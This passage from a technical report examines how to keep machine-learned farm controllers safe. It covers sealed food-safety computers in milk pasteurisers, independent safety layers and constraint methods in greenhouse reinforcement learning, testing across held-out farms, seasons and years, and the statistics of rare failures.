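where $T$ is the milk temperature, $Q$ the flow rate, $t$ the time since conditions returned to normal, and $\wedge$ means "and". Milk that flows too fast spends too little time in the tube, while a reading below 5% of the maximum suggests that the meter has lost its signal. The last condition governs the return to normal operation, because it keeps the valve diverted until the milk in the tube has had its full holding time. A second part of the valve then waits for a switch to confirm that the first part has really moved.

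The other criteria protect that short rule from other software, people and power failures. Each pasteuriser must have its own computer, used only for food safety and not for the routine running of the plant. The *Grade "A" Pasteurized Milk Ordinance* (2023), a model law that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes for states to adopt, has closely similar text in Appendix H and explains why. Hard-wired controls monitor the process continuously, but a computer does its tasks one after another. It might be in contact with the valve for a millisecond and then spend 100 milliseconds on other tasks, during which the valve stays in the forward-flow position whatever the temperature.

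That gap is harmless unless something makes it longer. Both documents therefore require the computer to read every input and update every output at least once a second. In a plant that handles 10,000 litres an hour, about 2.8 litres pass the valve in that time. The US text also bans program instructions, such as "GOTO", that could change the order of the tasks. Even printing the temperature chart must not occupy the computer for more than a second.

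The Canadian criteria do not allow any other computer to control the food-safety computer. It must not have an address that another system could use, and a host computer must not be able to override it or put it on standby. Other computers may read its status, but only through relays, diodes or optical couplers that stop an outside signal from driving the valve.

The milk must divert whenever the computer loses power, is on standby or is running its start-up checks. Some industrial controllers have a "last state" switch that returns every output to the position it held before a power cut. In a pasteuriser, that could send milk forward after it had cooled in the tube, so both documents require the fail-safe setting.

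The program is stored in read-only memory behind a seal. In the United States, the regulatory agency applies the seal, and the vendor must supply a procedure for checking that the computer is running the correct version. Many controllers let a technician force an output on or off regardless of the program. Indicator lights must show when this function is active, and all forced settings must be cleared before the computer is sealed. The Canadian criteria ban all operator override switches, while the US text bans any that can be reached without breaking a seal.

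The Canadian Food Inspection Agency also describes a test of the computer's independence. With the pasteuriser set to process milk, the tester tries to force on the outputs used for cleaning. The valve and the booster pump, which helps feed raw milk into the system, must not respond. Anyone installing a learned controller could run a similar test by having the controller issue the worst commands it can and checking whether the protected equipment moves.

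These US details come from the 2023 Revision, which was still the newest in the FDA's *National Conference on Interstate Milk Shipments (NCIMS) Model Documents* in May 2026. Oregon Department of Agriculture's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes adopting a 2025 Revision. Idaho State Department of Agriculture's *2025 PMO Changes* lists the accepted amendments, including one that updates flow-meter timing for processes hotter than ordinary pasteurisation. None of the descriptions mentions the computer criteria, but 17 are labelled only "PMO revision", so a designer should compare Appendix H in both versions. The version in force also depends on the state. In Washington, the 2023 Revision took effect only in December 2025, according to Washington State Department of Agriculture's *WSR 25-23-037* (2025).

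### What the pasteuriser criteria exclude and permit

The criteria do not mention machine learning, so any ban on it has to follow from their other requirements. A small neural network could meet several of those, because an engineer could freeze it, store it in read-only memory, seal it and run it many times a second.

The obstacle is that both documents require the program to follow published logic diagrams, with only minor modifications to suit a particular pasteuriser. The diagrams consist of comparisons, timers and switch positions, so a network that judged whether milk was safe would hardly count as a minor modification. It would also undermine the FDA's argument for allowing computers in this role, which is that the programs are short enough to make free of errors. The seal requirement alone would rule out a model that kept learning in use.

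A designer might instead keep the fixed rule and feed it a learned estimate of the milk's temperature. Both documents appear to rule this out too, because they call for tests of the recording thermometer's accuracy and speed of response, and an estimate calculated from other readings has no probe to test.

The criteria allow many uses of a learned model outside the safety function. The US text lets another computer request that a valve or pump operate, and the food-safety computer grants or refuses the request. A learned model on a separate machine could schedule production, predict when the heat exchanger needs cleaning, or request that a pump start. It could probably also adjust the heating, although a dairy would be wise to agree on the boundary with its inspector first.

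Suppose such a model saves gas by heating milk to 72.3 °C instead of 74 °C. Small fluctuations will then take the milk below 72 °C more often, and the valve will divert it each time. The dairy loses production but consumers remain protected, which is the right trade-off for a safety layer. If the model's reward counts gas but not diverted milk, it will continue to favour the lower temperature.

The rule protects only against the hazards written into it. The diversion valve guards against underheated milk, and a pressure condition on the booster pump guards against raw milk leaking into pasteurised milk inside the heat exchanger. Neither would react if a learned scheduler cut the cleaning cycle short.

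### Where a safety layer fails

Pasteurisation is an unusually favourable case. One temperature reading is enough to detect most of the danger, and unlike most farm processes, pasteurisation has a simple safe state, because the milk can be diverted safely at any hour and in any season.

| Process | Candidate safe state | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Milk pasteuriser | Milk diverted for reheating | Almost never, though production stops |
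| Weed sprayer | Nozzles closed | Rarely, though weeds survive until the next pass |
| Driverless tractor | Stopped | On a road or a railway crossing |
| Poultry house | All fans on | On a cold night with young chicks |
| Heated greenhouse | Vents shut, heating on | On a sunny day |

In the poultry house and the greenhouse, the right response depends on the conditions. A designer can use two triggers, so that the poultry house goes to full ventilation when it is too hot and to timed minimum ventilation when it is too cold. Each extra condition makes the rule harder to test. Some situations also have no safe response. If the outside air is dangerously hot and the cooling pads have run dry, no fan setting will save the birds in a full house, so the farmer has to prevent that situation by stocking fewer birds or storing water.

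Independence can also be lost by accident. Two probes may hang behind the same feed pipe, or a technician may have adjusted both against the same faulty thermometer. A safety layer that runs on the learned controller's computer will stop when that computer stops. The separate pasteuriser computer avoids this problem.

Limits that are safe one at a time can be dangerous together. The simulated tomato greenhouse of van Laatum and colleagues can inject up to 5 mg of carbon dioxide per square metre of floor each second, and it can shut its vents completely. If there are 5 m of air above the floor, injecting at the maximum rate with the vents shut adds 1 mg per cubic metre each second, or about 33 parts per million (ppm) a minute. At night, when the crop takes up no carbon dioxide, the concentration would rise from 1,000 ppm to 5,000 ppm, a common eight-hour workplace limit, in two hours. Leaks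 would slow the rise and might stop it short of that level.

The study's controllers are penalized for high carbon dioxide, so they have no incentive to inject it heavily while the vents are shut, but a faulty sensor could cause them to. A safety layer that checked each command only against its own range would allow both the heavy injection and the closed vents. The layer needs to limit the measured concentration, using its own sensor, or forbid heavy injection while the vents are shut.

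### Penalties, budgets and prohibitions in greenhouse research

A learned controller that respects limits by itself would trip the safety layer less often. Greenhouse researchers have tried several ways of building one, and they differ in how much protection the limit really gives. The most common is the penalty described earlier, which charges the controller for each violation:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t-\lambda c_t\big)\Big]$$

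Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over many runs under that policy, $r_t$ is the profit at step $t$, $c_t$ measures how far the climate is outside its permitted range, and $\lambda$ is a fixed price. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* uses penalties of this kind in a 40-day simulation of winter lettuce with half-hour steps. The temperature should stay between 10 and 20 °C. At each step, every degree outside that range costs half a cent (€0.005) per square metre, while heating at full power costs about one cent. The controller will therefore let the air be a degree too cold whenever preventing it would cost more than half a cent.

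Profit figures alone can hide this behaviour. When the study added uncertainty to the simulated greenhouse, reinforcement learning (RL) alone earned more than model predictive control (MPC) in the tests where MPC planned only a short time ahead. But RL's total score, which is profit minus penalties, was lower because it made some of its extra money by breaking the climate limits. Anyone using a supplier's profit figures to judge a controller also needs to see its violations.

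The study's hybrid controller uses a policy trained by reinforcement learning to help model predictive control (MPC) account for effects beyond its planning period. The policy predicts what state the greenhouse should be in at the end of that period, and MPC must produce a plan that ends close to that state. The hybrid scored higher than ordinary MPC when both planned about an hour ahead, but in simulations without uncertainty the difference disappeared when they planned more than four hours ahead. Without the required end state, the hybrid did about as well as ordinary MPC.

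Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed price with a budget. The grower states how much total violation is acceptable, $d$, and the software looks for the most profitable policy that stays within it on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

$J_r$ is the expected profit, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight. During training, the software still uses a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, but adjusts it after every four simulated seasons:

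$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-d)\big)$$

The penalty on violations rises when they exceed the budget $d$ and falls when they are below it. The step size $\alpha$ was 0.01 and $d$ was 0.7. This spares the designer from guessing a suitable penalty, since one that is too low permits violations and one that is too high makes the controller overcautious.

A budget still permits serious individual violations. Under the study's weights, each degree above 20 °C uses 0.005 of the budget per half-hour step. Ignoring the discount, the whole 0.7 would cover five hours at 34 °C if the rest of the season had no violations. Because the budget applies to an average over many runs, one season in ten could use ten times the budget if the other nine had no violations. The discount weakens the limit further, because with the study's $\gamma$ of 0.98 per half-hour, a violation on the tenth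 day counts for less than a thousandth as much as the same violation on the first. A grower who wants a seasonal limit should check that the software adds up violations without discounting.

The simulations compared the budget with a fixed-penalty controller on lettuce. Two of the versions also took the time of day as an input, and one of those used a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a newer type of neural network.

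| Controller | Profit, € per m² | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.782 ± 0.146 | 0.858 ± 0.027 |
| Budget only | 3.543 ± 0.061 | 0.695 ± 0.026 |
| Budget and time of day | 3.755 ± 0.165 | 0.710 ± 0.025 |
| Budget, time of day and newer network | 3.892 ± 0.147 | 0.698 ± 0.029 |

Liu and colleagues emphasise the 18.65% reduction in violations and 2.91% increase in profit between the first and last rows. The second row shows that the budget alone cut violations by 19% but also cut profit by about 6%. The other two changes recovered the lost profit, and they might have helped the fixed-penalty controller too. The 2.91% gain is also smaller than the reported spread of 3.78 percentage points, so it may be chance. The reduction in violations is much larger than its spread. But the last controller averages 0.698 against a budget of 0.7, and if its runs scatter evenly around that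 average, nearly half of them exceed the budget.

A prohibition is stricter than a price or a budget because it applies at every step:

$$x(t)\in X_{\text{safe}}\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every disturbance considered}$$

Here $x(t)$ is the state of the greenhouse and $X_{\text{safe}}$ the set of permitted states. Limits on actuators are easy to enforce this way. In the two studies that combine RL with MPC, the policy chooses a number $a(t)$ between −1 and 1, and the software converts it into a setting:

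$$u(t)=\max\big(u_{\min},\,\min(u_{\max},\,u(t-1)+a(t)\,\delta u_{\max})\big)$$

The setting $u(t)$ stays in range and moves by no more than a fixed step, whatever the policy chooses. Nobody can guarantee the air temperature in the same way, because the weather also affects it. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* therefore treats the climate limits as penalties even in its MPC, and plans for at most 78% humidity to leave a margin below the true limit of 80%.

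A safety filter comes closer to a prohibition. One type, a control barrier function, measures the distance to a limit, for example $h=30-T$ for a maximum of 30 °C, and allows only commands for which

$$h(t+1)\ge(1-\beta)\,h(t)$$

With $\beta$ at 0.2, the air may warm by up to 1 °C in the next step when it is at 25 °C, but by only 0.2 °C when it is at 29 °C. If a command would warm the air more than this, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that passes. Liu and colleagues decided against such filters because the filters usually need a very accurate model of the greenhouse. That objection is fair for a filter that lets the controller work right up to the limit, but it matters less for a thermostat with a wide trigger margin, which needs only a cautious estimate of how fast the air can warm.

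Van Laatum and colleagues add a different check to their tomato controller. At each five-minute step, the RL policy generates a plan for the next hour and MPC tries to improve it. The software scores both plans and carries out the first action of the better one. On the 25 weather records not used in training, the combination scored 54% higher than RL alone and 80% higher than MPC alone with the same one-hour horizon. The score is revenue minus costs and penalties, so a modest change in money can change it by a large percentage.

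The controller chooses between the policy's plan and the optimiser's because the optimiser sometimes returns a worse plan than the policy proposed. This choice does not provide a safety layer. Both plans rely on the same measurements, weather forecast and greenhouse model, so one wrong input can spoil both.

### From simulation to a real greenhouse

These studies all tested their controllers in much easier conditions than those in a working greenhouse. Liu and colleagues varied the 28 parameters of their model by up to 2.5%, but drew new values every half-hour, so an error at one step tended to cancel out over the next few. *RL-Guided MPC for Autonomous Greenhouse Control* varied the parameters by up to 5%, kept the same errors for a whole season, and repeated the test 30 times. That test is harder but still mild, because the dirty fan shutters described earlier cause a far larger error.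 Van Laatum and colleagues used one model both to simulate the greenhouse and to plan, so the planner's model matched the simulated greenhouse exactly.

All three studies also gave their controllers perfect weather forecasts. In the lettuce studies, the controllers also received the dry weight of the growing crop, which a grower cannot read from a sensor. The lettuce weather data came from a single late winter at Bleiswijk in the Netherlands, with random noise added in Liu's study, and each tomato simulation lasted one day. None of the tests included a stuck vent, a drifting probe or a power cut. The results are good evidence about which method trades profit against violations more efficiently in a simulator, but they do not show that any of these controllers would be safe in a real greenhouse.

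Trials with real crops are scarcer. The best known is the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, run by Wageningen University & Research in the Netherlands. In the first edition, in 2018, teams grew cucumbers remotely. They used algorithms to choose targets that the greenhouse's own climate computer then followed, so the contest did not test learned controllers that drive the vents and boiler directly. A trial in a few compartments over one season can show whether a crop is profitable, but it is too small to measure rare failures.

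A commercial grower can divide authority the same way without replacing the climate computer. Separate thermostats for frost and overheating, each with its own probe, provide a backup if the climate computer itself fails.

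## Testing across seasons and sites before release

The greenhouse simulations described above tested controllers in conditions close to those they had trained in. In use, a controller will encounter farms, animals and years that were not in its training data. Before release, developers should therefore keep some farms, animals and years out of training and measure how far performance falls on them.

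### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ stand for what a model receives, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and $y$ for what it has to predict, such as whether a plant is a weed. Either of two products gives the probability of both occurring together:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Distribution shift can change any of these terms, and the remedy depends on which one.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, but not the distribution of labels given an input, $p(y\mid x)$. Suppose a weed sprayer's model was trained on images taken around midday, but the farmer sprays at dusk. The plants are the same, but the model has seen few images with long shadows. Adding dusk images to the training data should help.

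Label shift is a change in how often each outcome occurs, $p(y)$, while the distribution of inputs for each outcome, $p(x\mid y)$, stays the same. Suppose a milking robot detects 90% of abnormal milk and wrongly flags 5% of normal milk. If 10% of milkings are abnormal, 1,000 milkings produce 90 correct flags and 45 false ones, so two flags in three are right. On a healthier farm where only 1% are abnormal, the same robot produces 9 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Its detection and false-flag rates are unchanged, but staff may stop trusting its flags. A stricter threshold for raising a flag may be enough to fix this, but the robot would then miss more abnormal milk.

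Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$, the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, a new tomato variety may need water at a soil moisture reading that was safe for the old one. The effect of a command can also change, as when dirty shutters reduce a fan's airflow. More data from the old conditions will not correct either problem.

Many drift detectors find shifts in inputs by comparing new readings with the training records. They can miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, because every reading may still look ordinary. A release test therefore needs measured outcomes, such as a person's identification of the plants. It also has to allow for several shifts at once, because a wet summer can alter the light in the images, the amount of disease and the crop's response to water.

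### Why a random split overstates performance

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle the records, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. This is fair if the records are independent, but farm records come in clusters. *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize* (Uka, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) used records of cattle posture taken once a minute. The weather station reported only every 15 minutes, so each reading was carried forward until the next. A random split can put a cow's record for 10:01 in the training set and her record for 10:02, with the same weather reading, in the test set. A model can then do well by recognising the cow and that morning's weather readings.

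Photographs of diseased leaves have the same problem. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) describes a classifier that made one error on 772 test images, an accuracy of 99.87%. The images came from PlantVillage, a public collection with plain backgrounds and, in some cases, several pictures of the same leaf. They were split at random, so near-copies could appear in both the training and test sets. The developers also used the test images to decide when to stop training, which raises the score further. They acknowledge both problems.

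Removing duplicate images does not stop a model from relying on irrelevant backgrounds. *CropCop* (2026), which describes a 120-class plant-health model, reports 3,233 duplicate relationships that crossed the old split of its image collection. On a new, clean split, a model shown only the borders of the images still named the right class 23.74% of the time, compared with less than 1% for random guessing. The backgrounds evidently helped to identify many of the classes, and the paper does not claim that its final score represents performance in the field.

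A classifier can also predict the label from the time a photograph was taken. *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session* (2026) compares a classifier that received only environmental sensor readings with one that received only timestamps. On one of the datasets, neither was detectably better than the other, and both scored lower when tested on whole series of photographs excluded from training. Some of the remaining score may come from the date, because several series can be taken on the same day.

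Random splits can inflate a model's score enough to change a decision. Adjei (2026), in *Do Foundation Model Embeddings Improve Cross-Country Crop Yield Generalisation?*, predicted maize yields in sub-Saharan Africa and measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in yield that a model explains. Random splits within countries gave $R^2$ values 0.22 to 0.38 higher than tests on a country left out of training. For one model, $R^2$ on the left-out countries was −0.027, slightly worse than predicting the average yield every time.

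### Holding out whole farms, animals and years

The remedy is to hold out the whole unit that will be new when the controller is in use.

| Planned use | Keep entirely out of training |
|---|---|
| New animals in a known herd | All records from the test animals |
| Next year on a known farm | All records from the test year |
| New farms | All records from the test farms, in every year |
| New farms in later years | The test farms, and every farm's records from the test years |

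The test in the last row is the hardest and the closest to what a supplier's customers will experience. If a company has data from only a few farms, it can hold out each farm in turn. Each time, it has to remake every choice that uses data, including which sensors to keep and when to stop training, without the held-out farm's data. Otherwise information about that farm leaks into the model.

Kang (2026), in *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability*, shows why rotation matters. The task was to label the ground ahead of a farm machine in Korean paddies and dry fields to determine where it should drive. The public dataset placed each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, but separate recordings were made on the same plots. Kang used the GPS tracks to group recordings that came within 11 m of each other and found only three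 distinct sites.

A near-infrared camera seemed better than a colour camera at finding the edge of a paddy when tested on the dataset's own split. When Kang instead tested on sites held out of training, it had no consistent advantage on any of the five types of ground. Two apparent benefits at one held-out site reversed when a different site was held out. A manufacturer that relied on the original split could have paid for a camera with no reliable benefit and trusted it at the edge of a flooded field. Kang's results come from a small sample of three sites, all in clear daytime weather.

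Kang's result is about ground, so it cannot show how well a driverless tractor detects people or a sprayer detects weeds on an unfamiliar farm. For those tasks, a buyer should ask for the number of misses on each held-out farm, because an average can hide one farm where the detector works badly. The test should also include people who are crouching, partly hidden by crops or seen through dust, because a person standing in an open field is the easiest to detect.

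Holding out whole sites can be too harsh a test for a controller that will be used only in the greenhouse that supplied its data. Kang cites work by Wadoux and colleagues, who found that this method badly underestimates a map's accuracy within a region that the training samples already cover. For such a controller, the grower can reasonably include the greenhouse in training and hold out years instead.

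### Cattle posture in a second year

The study by Uka and colleagues is unusual because it repeats the test a year later. It used a model to classify animals in a grazing beef herd in Brandenburg, Germany, as lying or standing. Changes in lying time can indicate lameness or heat stress, so a model like this could plausibly provide input to an alarm or a cooling system. The animals wore collars that recorded movement, and many also carried a rumen bolus, a sensor in the stomach that records temperature and rumination. Observers labelled 24,231 minutes from 106 animals on nine days in 2024. The later test used 43 animals that were not in the 2024 data, observed on three days in August 2025.

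They scored the model with macro-F1. For each posture, F1 combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two postures, so a model that failed to detect lying down would score poorly, even though that posture accounted for only about 20% of the records.

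| Test | All sensors | Collar only |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of minutes, 2024 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| New animals, 2024, minutes pooled | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| New animals, 2024, averaged per animal | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| New animals, 2025, averaged per animal | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The fair comparison for the extra year is between 0.89 and 0.49, because both figures average over animals, but even this may exaggerate the drop. The separate scores for each posture are easier to interpret. The score for standing fell from 0.96 to 0.86 and the score for lying fell from 0.81 to 0.41, so the model lost much of its ability to detect lying. These two 2025 scores average about 0.64, compared with the overall figure of 0.49. The overall figure may be lower because of how the calculation treated animals that showed only one posture while observers were present.

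The additional sensors improved predictions in 2024 but worsened them in 2025. Adding the bolus to the collar lowered the 2025 score for lying from 0.52 to 0.14. The full model still relied heavily on bolus activity, although the signal no longer predicted posture as it had before. A second classifier predicted each record's year from its sensor readings. It scored 0.99 with all the sensors, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but only 0.69 with movement data alone. The posture model had evidently learned many patterns specific to one summer from the weather and bolus readings.

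The 2024 averages also hid poor results for some cows. When the researchers held out one animal at a time, the standard deviation of the lying score was 0.27, and for some cows the model did little better than chance. A farmer using it to look for lame cows would need to know which animals it works poorly for.

The 2025 test changed the animals and the year together, so it cannot separate their effects, although the 2024 results suggest that new animals alone cause a much smaller drop in performance. The 2025 test covered one herd on three summer days, all before noon. The postures may also have been harder to tell apart that year. The exact size of the drop should not be applied to other herds, but a supplier with only one year of data cannot rule out a similar one.

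### A crop map in the wrong season

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a much larger model over a much wider area. NASA and IBM trained the 600-million-parameter model, Prithvi-EO-2.0, on a large archive of satellite images, then adapted it to crop mapping with about 5,000 labelled samples from the United States. It does not control anything, but takes three images of the same place from different dates and assigns each 30-metre pixel to one of 13 classes, such as corn, winter wheat or forest.

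Kolluru and colleagues ran the released model, without retraining it, on 37 combinations of area and season in 12 countries on three continents. They compared its maps with the official or research crop map for each region.

| Region | Events | Mean accuracy | Mean macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| South America | 7 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Canada | 9 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Europe | 9 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

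Europe has the lowest accuracy, but Canada has the lowest macro-F1. A few types of land cover dominate the Canadian scenes, so the model could get many pixels right while missing the less common crops. The comparison maps also contain errors. The European map has a published accuracy of about 80%, so some disagreements with it may not be Prithvi's mistakes.

#### Changing only the dates

To separate season from place, the researchers built eight matched pairs. Both members of a pair covered the same location in the same year, but one used images from the growing season and the other used images from outside it. They then compared accuracy with the model's stated confidence, using expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

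$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $n$ is the total, $\text{acc}(b)$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence. The study used 15 bins. Suppose a weed detector labels 600 plants with 90% confidence and gets 540 right, then labels 400 with 70% confidence and gets 200 right. The gap between accuracy and confidence is zero for the first group and 0.2 for the second, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

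In the table, each arrow runs from the growing season to the off-season. The last column gives entropy, a separate measure of uncertainty.

| Site | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kearney, Nebraska | 0.84 → 0.36 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.004 → 0.401 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Urbana, Illinois | 0.76 → 0.10 | 0.78 → 0.57 | 0.027 → 0.463 | 0.68 → 1.24 |
| Wichita Falls, Texas | 0.69 → 0.56 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.030 → 0.076 | 1.05 → 1.12 |
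| Dimmitt, Texas | 0.46 → 0.23 | 0.57 → 0.52 | 0.113 → 0.295 | 1.26 → 1.36 |
| Santa Maria, Brazil | 0.69 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.62 | 0.059 → 0.185 | 0.77 → 1.09 |
| Giurgiu, Romania | 0.43 → 0.19 | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.187 → 0.423 | 1.10 → 1.17 |
| Thizy, France | 0.56 → 0.53 | 0.59 → 0.56 | 0.032 → 0.028 | 1.14 → 1.32 |
| Rainy River, Canada | 0.64 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.61 | 0.025 → 0.129 | 0.90 → 1.21 |

Accuracy fell in all eight pairs, and calibration error rose in seven. At Kearney, the model lost more than half its accuracy, but its average confidence was still 0.76. Between 12% and 51% of each off-season scene was mislabeled with a confidence of 0.50 or more. That threshold is fairly low, since even a well-calibrated model would be wrong about half the time at a confidence of 0.50. The errors at Kearney were more troubling because the model assigned 39% of the scene to the class "other" with an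 average confidence of 0.77, and virtually none of those labels were right.

Thizy is the exception, and it shows a limit of ECE. The off-season map there was wrong on nearly half its pixels, but the model's confidence was about right, so its calibration error was tiny. A low ECE means that a model's confidence matches its accuracy on average, not that the model is accurate enough to use. Calculating ECE also requires knowing the right answers, so it belongs in testing before release and in later spot checks.

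Kolluru and colleagues conclude that poor timing explains much of the apparent decline between continents. The pairs clearly show that timing matters, but not that it explains most of the European result, because the two European sites scored only 0.43 and 0.56 even with well-timed images.

#### What Monte Carlo dropout detected

Monte Carlo dropout is a way to estimate uncertainty without knowing the right answers. The software runs the same input through the network many times, randomly switching off some of its connections each time. Kolluru and colleagues used 20 runs, averaged the probabilities and calculated their entropy:

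$$H=-\sum_{c}\bar p_c\ln\bar p_c$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and with 13 classes it can reach about 2.56. The released model allows dropout only in its final part, so the method probably misses some of the model's uncertainty.

Entropy rose in all eight pairs, and the researchers recommend it over ordinary confidence as a warning signal. The table supports a more cautious conclusion, because mean confidence also fell in all eight pairs, as it should, although in some it barely changed. Entropy also varies too much between sites for a single alarm threshold to work. Six of the eight sites had higher entropy in their proper growing season than Kearney had off-season (0.76), so an alarm set low enough to detect the failure at Kearney would sound at all six. Entropy might still help users who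 can compare it with earlier, well-timed results from the same site, which new customers don't have.

#### Which fixes helped

Choosing the right image dates made the largest difference and required no retraining. Within the growing season, the model was most accurate with images 45 to 90 days apart, peaking at about 75 days. Gaps shorter than 30 days lowered accuracy by about 0.11. The need for widely spaced images limits any use that requires a quick answer, because a farmer deciding what to irrigate in June cannot wait for an image from August.

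The researchers also merged three pairs of classes that the model often confused, which reduced the 13 classes to 10. Accuracy rose at every event, by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but merging could not have lowered it, because it only turns some errors into correct answers. The 0.070 rise in macro-F1 is better evidence of a real improvement. One of the merged pairs, however, was alfalfa and fallow land. Combining them may be harmless on a regional map, but an irrigation controller needs to distinguish cropped fields from empty ones.

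The accuracy figures should not be applied to controllers, which use different sensors and act on what they measure. But a model can remain confident when someone uses it at the wrong time of year, and the same can happen with a controller if a grower enters the wrong planting date. The matched-pair design is also easy to copy. Testers keep the site and equipment the same, change one condition, and measure both accuracy and confidence.

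### Simulated crops in unusual weather

A controller needs a further test because its own decisions affect what happens next. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested policies that decide when to fertilise and irrigate simulated crops. One kind was a small language model that read a description of the field and wrote brief reasoning before choosing an action, and another was a conventional neural network. The researchers trained both with reinforcement learning (RL), using the same number of simulated seasons of ordinary weather.

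For the weather test, the researchers took 1,600 unused combinations of place and year for each crop and split them into five groups of 320. They first separated the coldest and the hottest, then divided the rest into the driest, the wettest and ordinary weather. Each test used 128 scenarios from one group. The scores are yields minus the cost of inputs, in tonnes of grain equivalent per hectare, averaged over three training runs.

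| Weather | Chickpea, language model | Chickpea, neural network | Potato, language model | Potato, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.06 | 0.51 | 8.55 | 5.99 |
| Drought | 1.85 | 0.54 | 6.83 | 3.29 |
| Wet | 1.57 | 0.17 | 9.62 | 7.42 |
| Hot | 1.49 | 0.32 | 10.77 | 7.69 |
| Cold | 0.74 | −0.80 | 7.86 | 5.28 |

The language model scored higher than the neural network in every row. This advantage may depend on the amount of training, because a version of the neural network that learned more from each batch of simulated seasons beat the language model in nine of the ten cases. The researchers trained that version only once, so they treat the result as exploratory.

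Unusual weather can lower a policy's score by reducing the yield, even if the policy copes well. Scores for potatoes were higher in hot scenarios than in ordinary ones, presumably because the potatoes grew better, and chickpeas may yield less in the cold. To separate the policy's effect from the weather's, a tester needs to compare the policy with a good reference policy in the same scenarios. The scripted reference in this study was not good enough, because in eight of the ten cases it scored slightly worse than applying no water or fertiliser.

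The worst results are more useful for judging safety than the averages. In 7.9% of the chickpea scenarios, the inputs the language model chose cost more than the crop was worth, compared with 43% for the neural network. On potatoes, this happened in 2 of the language model's 1,920 runs. In a separate test on crops absent from training, the language model did worse than doing nothing in 33% of scenarios, even though its average was well above that baseline.

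All of this took place in simulation. A group containing a fifth of the available weather is also much milder than a record heatwave, so a good score on it is no evidence of how a controller would perform on the worst day in 20 years.

### What a few good seasons can prove

Field trials avoid the simulator's errors, but they produce evidence slowly. Suppose a controller has the same probability $p$ of a serious failure in each season, and seasons are independent. The chance of $n$ seasons without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

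$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Seasons without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per season |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |

A controller that fails in 45% of seasons would still have about a 5% chance of getting through five seasons without a failure, so five clean seasons cannot rule out a failure rate that high. The 45% is an upper bound, not the likely failure rate, and it rises to 66% if the controller fails in one of the five seasons.

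Suppliers often try to build a record faster by running many sites at once. This helps less than it seems to, because farms in one region share the same weather, disease pressure and software version. A standard correction for clustered data gives a rough idea of how much less:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seasons, $m$ the number of farms in each and $\rho$ the correlation between farms in the same season. If 20 farms run a controller for three years and $\rho$ is 0.5, the 60 farm-seasons are equivalent to about 5.7 independent ones. If none had a failure, the upper bound would be about 41%, compared with just under 5% for 60 independent seasons. Adding farms could never raise the equivalent number of independent seasons above $n/\rho$, which is six in this example. The true correlation is usually unknown, so a cautious assessor treats each year as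 a single observation, however many farms took part.

Testing on more farms reveals problems with particular soils, buildings and equipment, but it cannot show how the controller will behave in a summer that has not happened yet. Repeated production cycles within a year have the same limit. A broiler house may raise several flocks a year, but only one or two of them may be full-grown in hot weather.

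The same miscount occurs in simulation and mapping. One AgriManager test set had 130 scenarios, but these were ten repeats of 13 weather years, and Gui and colleagues warn that its effective sample size is 13. If a controller had no failures on that set, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 21%, rather than the 2% that 130 independent tests would give. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) similarly treats its roughly one million test pixels as 20 independent patches of land. For a person detector, 300 staged encounters without a miss would put the upper bound on the miss rate near 1% only if the encounters were independent. If they all took place in one field on one afternoon, they would provide little evidence about other conditions.

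The formula also assumes that the controller stays the same. A supplier that retrains its model every winter is testing a new one each year, and has to judge how much of the old record still applies. For harms as serious as losing a whole flock, even a 5% chance per season would be far too high, and hardly any product will be sold unchanged for 59 years. Evidence about protection against rare failures therefore has to come mainly from the safety layer, which a technician can test whenever needed.

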